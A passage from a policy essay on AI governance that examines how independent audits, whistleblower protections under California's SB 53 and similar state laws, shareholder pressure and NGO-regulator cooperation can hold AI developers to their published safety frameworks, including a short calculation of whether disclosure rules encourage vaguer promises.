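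An experiment by Esther Duflo and three other economists provides good evidence of this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real level was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. The results may also apply less well to AI safety, which is harder to measure than pollution.

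Illinois could borrow the idea. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. Finding enough auditors may be harder. California also considered annual audits but left them out of its final law. An earlier California State Assembly analysis shows that they would not have begun until 2030, to give a "nascent industry" time to grow.

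### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee may already know what an auditor would take weeks to find. SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. The law also prohibits misleading safety statements, so a researcher who knows that a published claim about catastrophic risk is false can report it under this protection.

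The California Legislature made it easier for an employee who sues to win. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can also intervene before the trial, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other staff into silence. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

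The protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer or marketing manager without those duties who discovers a false claim has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Second, the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention journalists, campaigners or outside evaluators. An employee who gave a document to the Midas Project would take a much greater risk than one who gave it to the attorney general.

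The Illinois rules are similar, but don't include California's special standard of proof. The New York law has no whistleblower section at all.

Limiting protection in this way is defensible, because officials can check a report without publishing a company's secrets or instructions for a cyberattack. But officials may have other priorities, and if they don't act on a report, SB 53 doesn't protect the employee for telling the public.

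### What shareholders can do

Shareholders own the company, so managers can't dismiss them as outsiders. They can question executives in private, propose resolutions and vote against directors. Brendel and colleagues found larger falls in emissions at accused companies with more climate-conscious investors, though the difference was too uncertain to prove much. They also cite research finding that when environmental and social proposals narrowly passed, the company's share price rose and it performed better in later years. Most proposals fail, so this finding covers only a small minority.

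Campaigners can pressure investors as well as companies. In 2022 more than 100 NGOs launched a campaign to make the fund manager Vanguard support climate action at the companies it invested in. A large fund holds shares in thousands of companies, so persuading one fund could achieve more than dozens of separate campaigns. But the fund has little reason to spend much time on any one company.

Investor pressure has been less useful against AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been private companies, so a campaign group could not buy a few shares and put forward a resolution at an annual meeting. Alphabet and Meta are listed, but their founders hold shares with extra votes, so outside shareholders can rarely defeat them. Investors also care mainly about returns. They have good reason to object to a false safety claim that could lead to a lawsuit, but may welcome one that brings in customers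 and is never exposed as false.

### How critics, regulators and insiders help one another

In 218 of the 1,211 campaigns in Brendel and colleagues' study (18%), NGOs announced that they were complaining to a regulator or government agency. NGOs announced plans to sue in 85 campaigns (7%). Yet the researchers found environmental or social enforcement actions against only 12 of the companies, and could link only one action to an allegation in the study.

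Asking a regulator for help appears almost never to work, with only one recorded success, but the true number is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. The researchers warn that their database of enforcement actions may be incomplete and may miss informal results, such as a regulator persuading a company to change a label or an advertising authority having an advertisement withdrawn. Some NGOs may also have announced complaints without filing them.

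Complaints can also help regulators in ways that enforcement records would not show. Brendel and colleagues report that European financial regulators have begun to use NGO reports as leads when looking for misleading environmental and social claims. Campaigners have tracked some companies for decades, while most regulators took up the subject recently. A regulator following up a campaign report can demand internal documents that the campaigners could not get.

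Information also flows from officials to critics. In February 2015 New York's attorney general ordered Target and other retailers to stop selling certain herbal supplements, after DNA tests showed the products didn't contain the advertised herbs. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, used the findings to campaign for stricter federal rules. This seems unusual, since NGOs relied on other people's public accusations in only 11 of the 1,211 campaigns.

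Disclosure laws seem to work better when critics are watching. Brendel and colleagues describe three studies. In Britain, the charity ActionAid campaigned to press large companies to obey a rule requiring them to disclose where their subsidiaries were. American fracking operators that had to disclose water pollutants cut their pollution more where local groups watched them closely. Mining and energy companies that had to publish their payments to foreign governments later paid those governments more if an NGO had previously shamed them. Areas with active campaigners may differ in other ways, such as having richer residents or stricter inspectors, so the campaigners may not explain the whole effect. Still, the studies fit a simple explanation, which is that disclosure laws give critics figures they need, and those figures change little unless someone reads them.

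The same thing could happen in AI. State law makes companies publish their frameworks, critics compare the frameworks with what the companies do, and employees can tell the attorney general what the documents leave out. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations, according to Curi. That could give investigators evidence from independent evaluators, but it could also make companies more reluctant to give evaluators access if they expect that the government may obtain anything evaluators see.

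### Does the law teach companies to promise less?

A ban on misleading safety statements probably strengthens critics but also discourages ambitious promises. Critics gain because a large developer can no longer delete its framework or refuse to publish one. It must also publish any policy change and the reason for it, so critics no longer need a web archive to discover the change. And a critic who shows that a company lied about following its framework also shows that it may have broken the law, which is harder to dismiss than a charge of hypocrisy.

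But California lets the company publish its explanation up to 30 days after making a change, so it could weaken a safeguard before telling the public. That would not be an open revision in the sense used for Anthropic's policy.

The law also makes it risky for companies to talk. The LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the argument that AI companies now have a reason to avoid mentioning catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing can't say anything false. But companies still have to publish their risk assessments, so the worry is more convincing for interviews, blog posts and informal remarks by staff, which are voluntary and often more candid than official documents. The good-faith exception should protect an honest opinion, but a cautious company lawyer may not want to rely on it.

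The effect on promises is more worrying, because the law punishes a company for breaking its framework but sets hardly any minimum standard for what the framework must promise. In the earlier invented example, a precise promise earned a company 10 points and a vague one earned 4, and a proven breach of the precise promise cost it 30. The company did better with the vague promise whenever its chance of missing the goal was above 20%. If a fine and the news coverage of it add another 10 points to the cost of a breach, that threshold falls to

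(10 − 4) / (30 + 10) = 15%

The company will now be vague about some goals that it would previously have stated precisely. Regulators could reverse this by making vagueness costly too. If officials and auditors criticised vague frameworks, and this cut the value of a vague promise from 4 points to 1, the company would prefer to be precise until its chance of missing the goal reached

(10 − 1) / (30 + 10) = 22.5%

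There is little evidence yet on whether SB 53 discourages companies from making safety promises. Less than two months after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, which is what we would expect if the law discouraged them. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and competition alone could explain the change.

Vague frameworks may be harder to defend under the New York bill than under California's law. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, which a few general sentences might satisfy. The New York bill requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so from January 2027 New York officials will have grounds to reject a framework that is too vague to violate.
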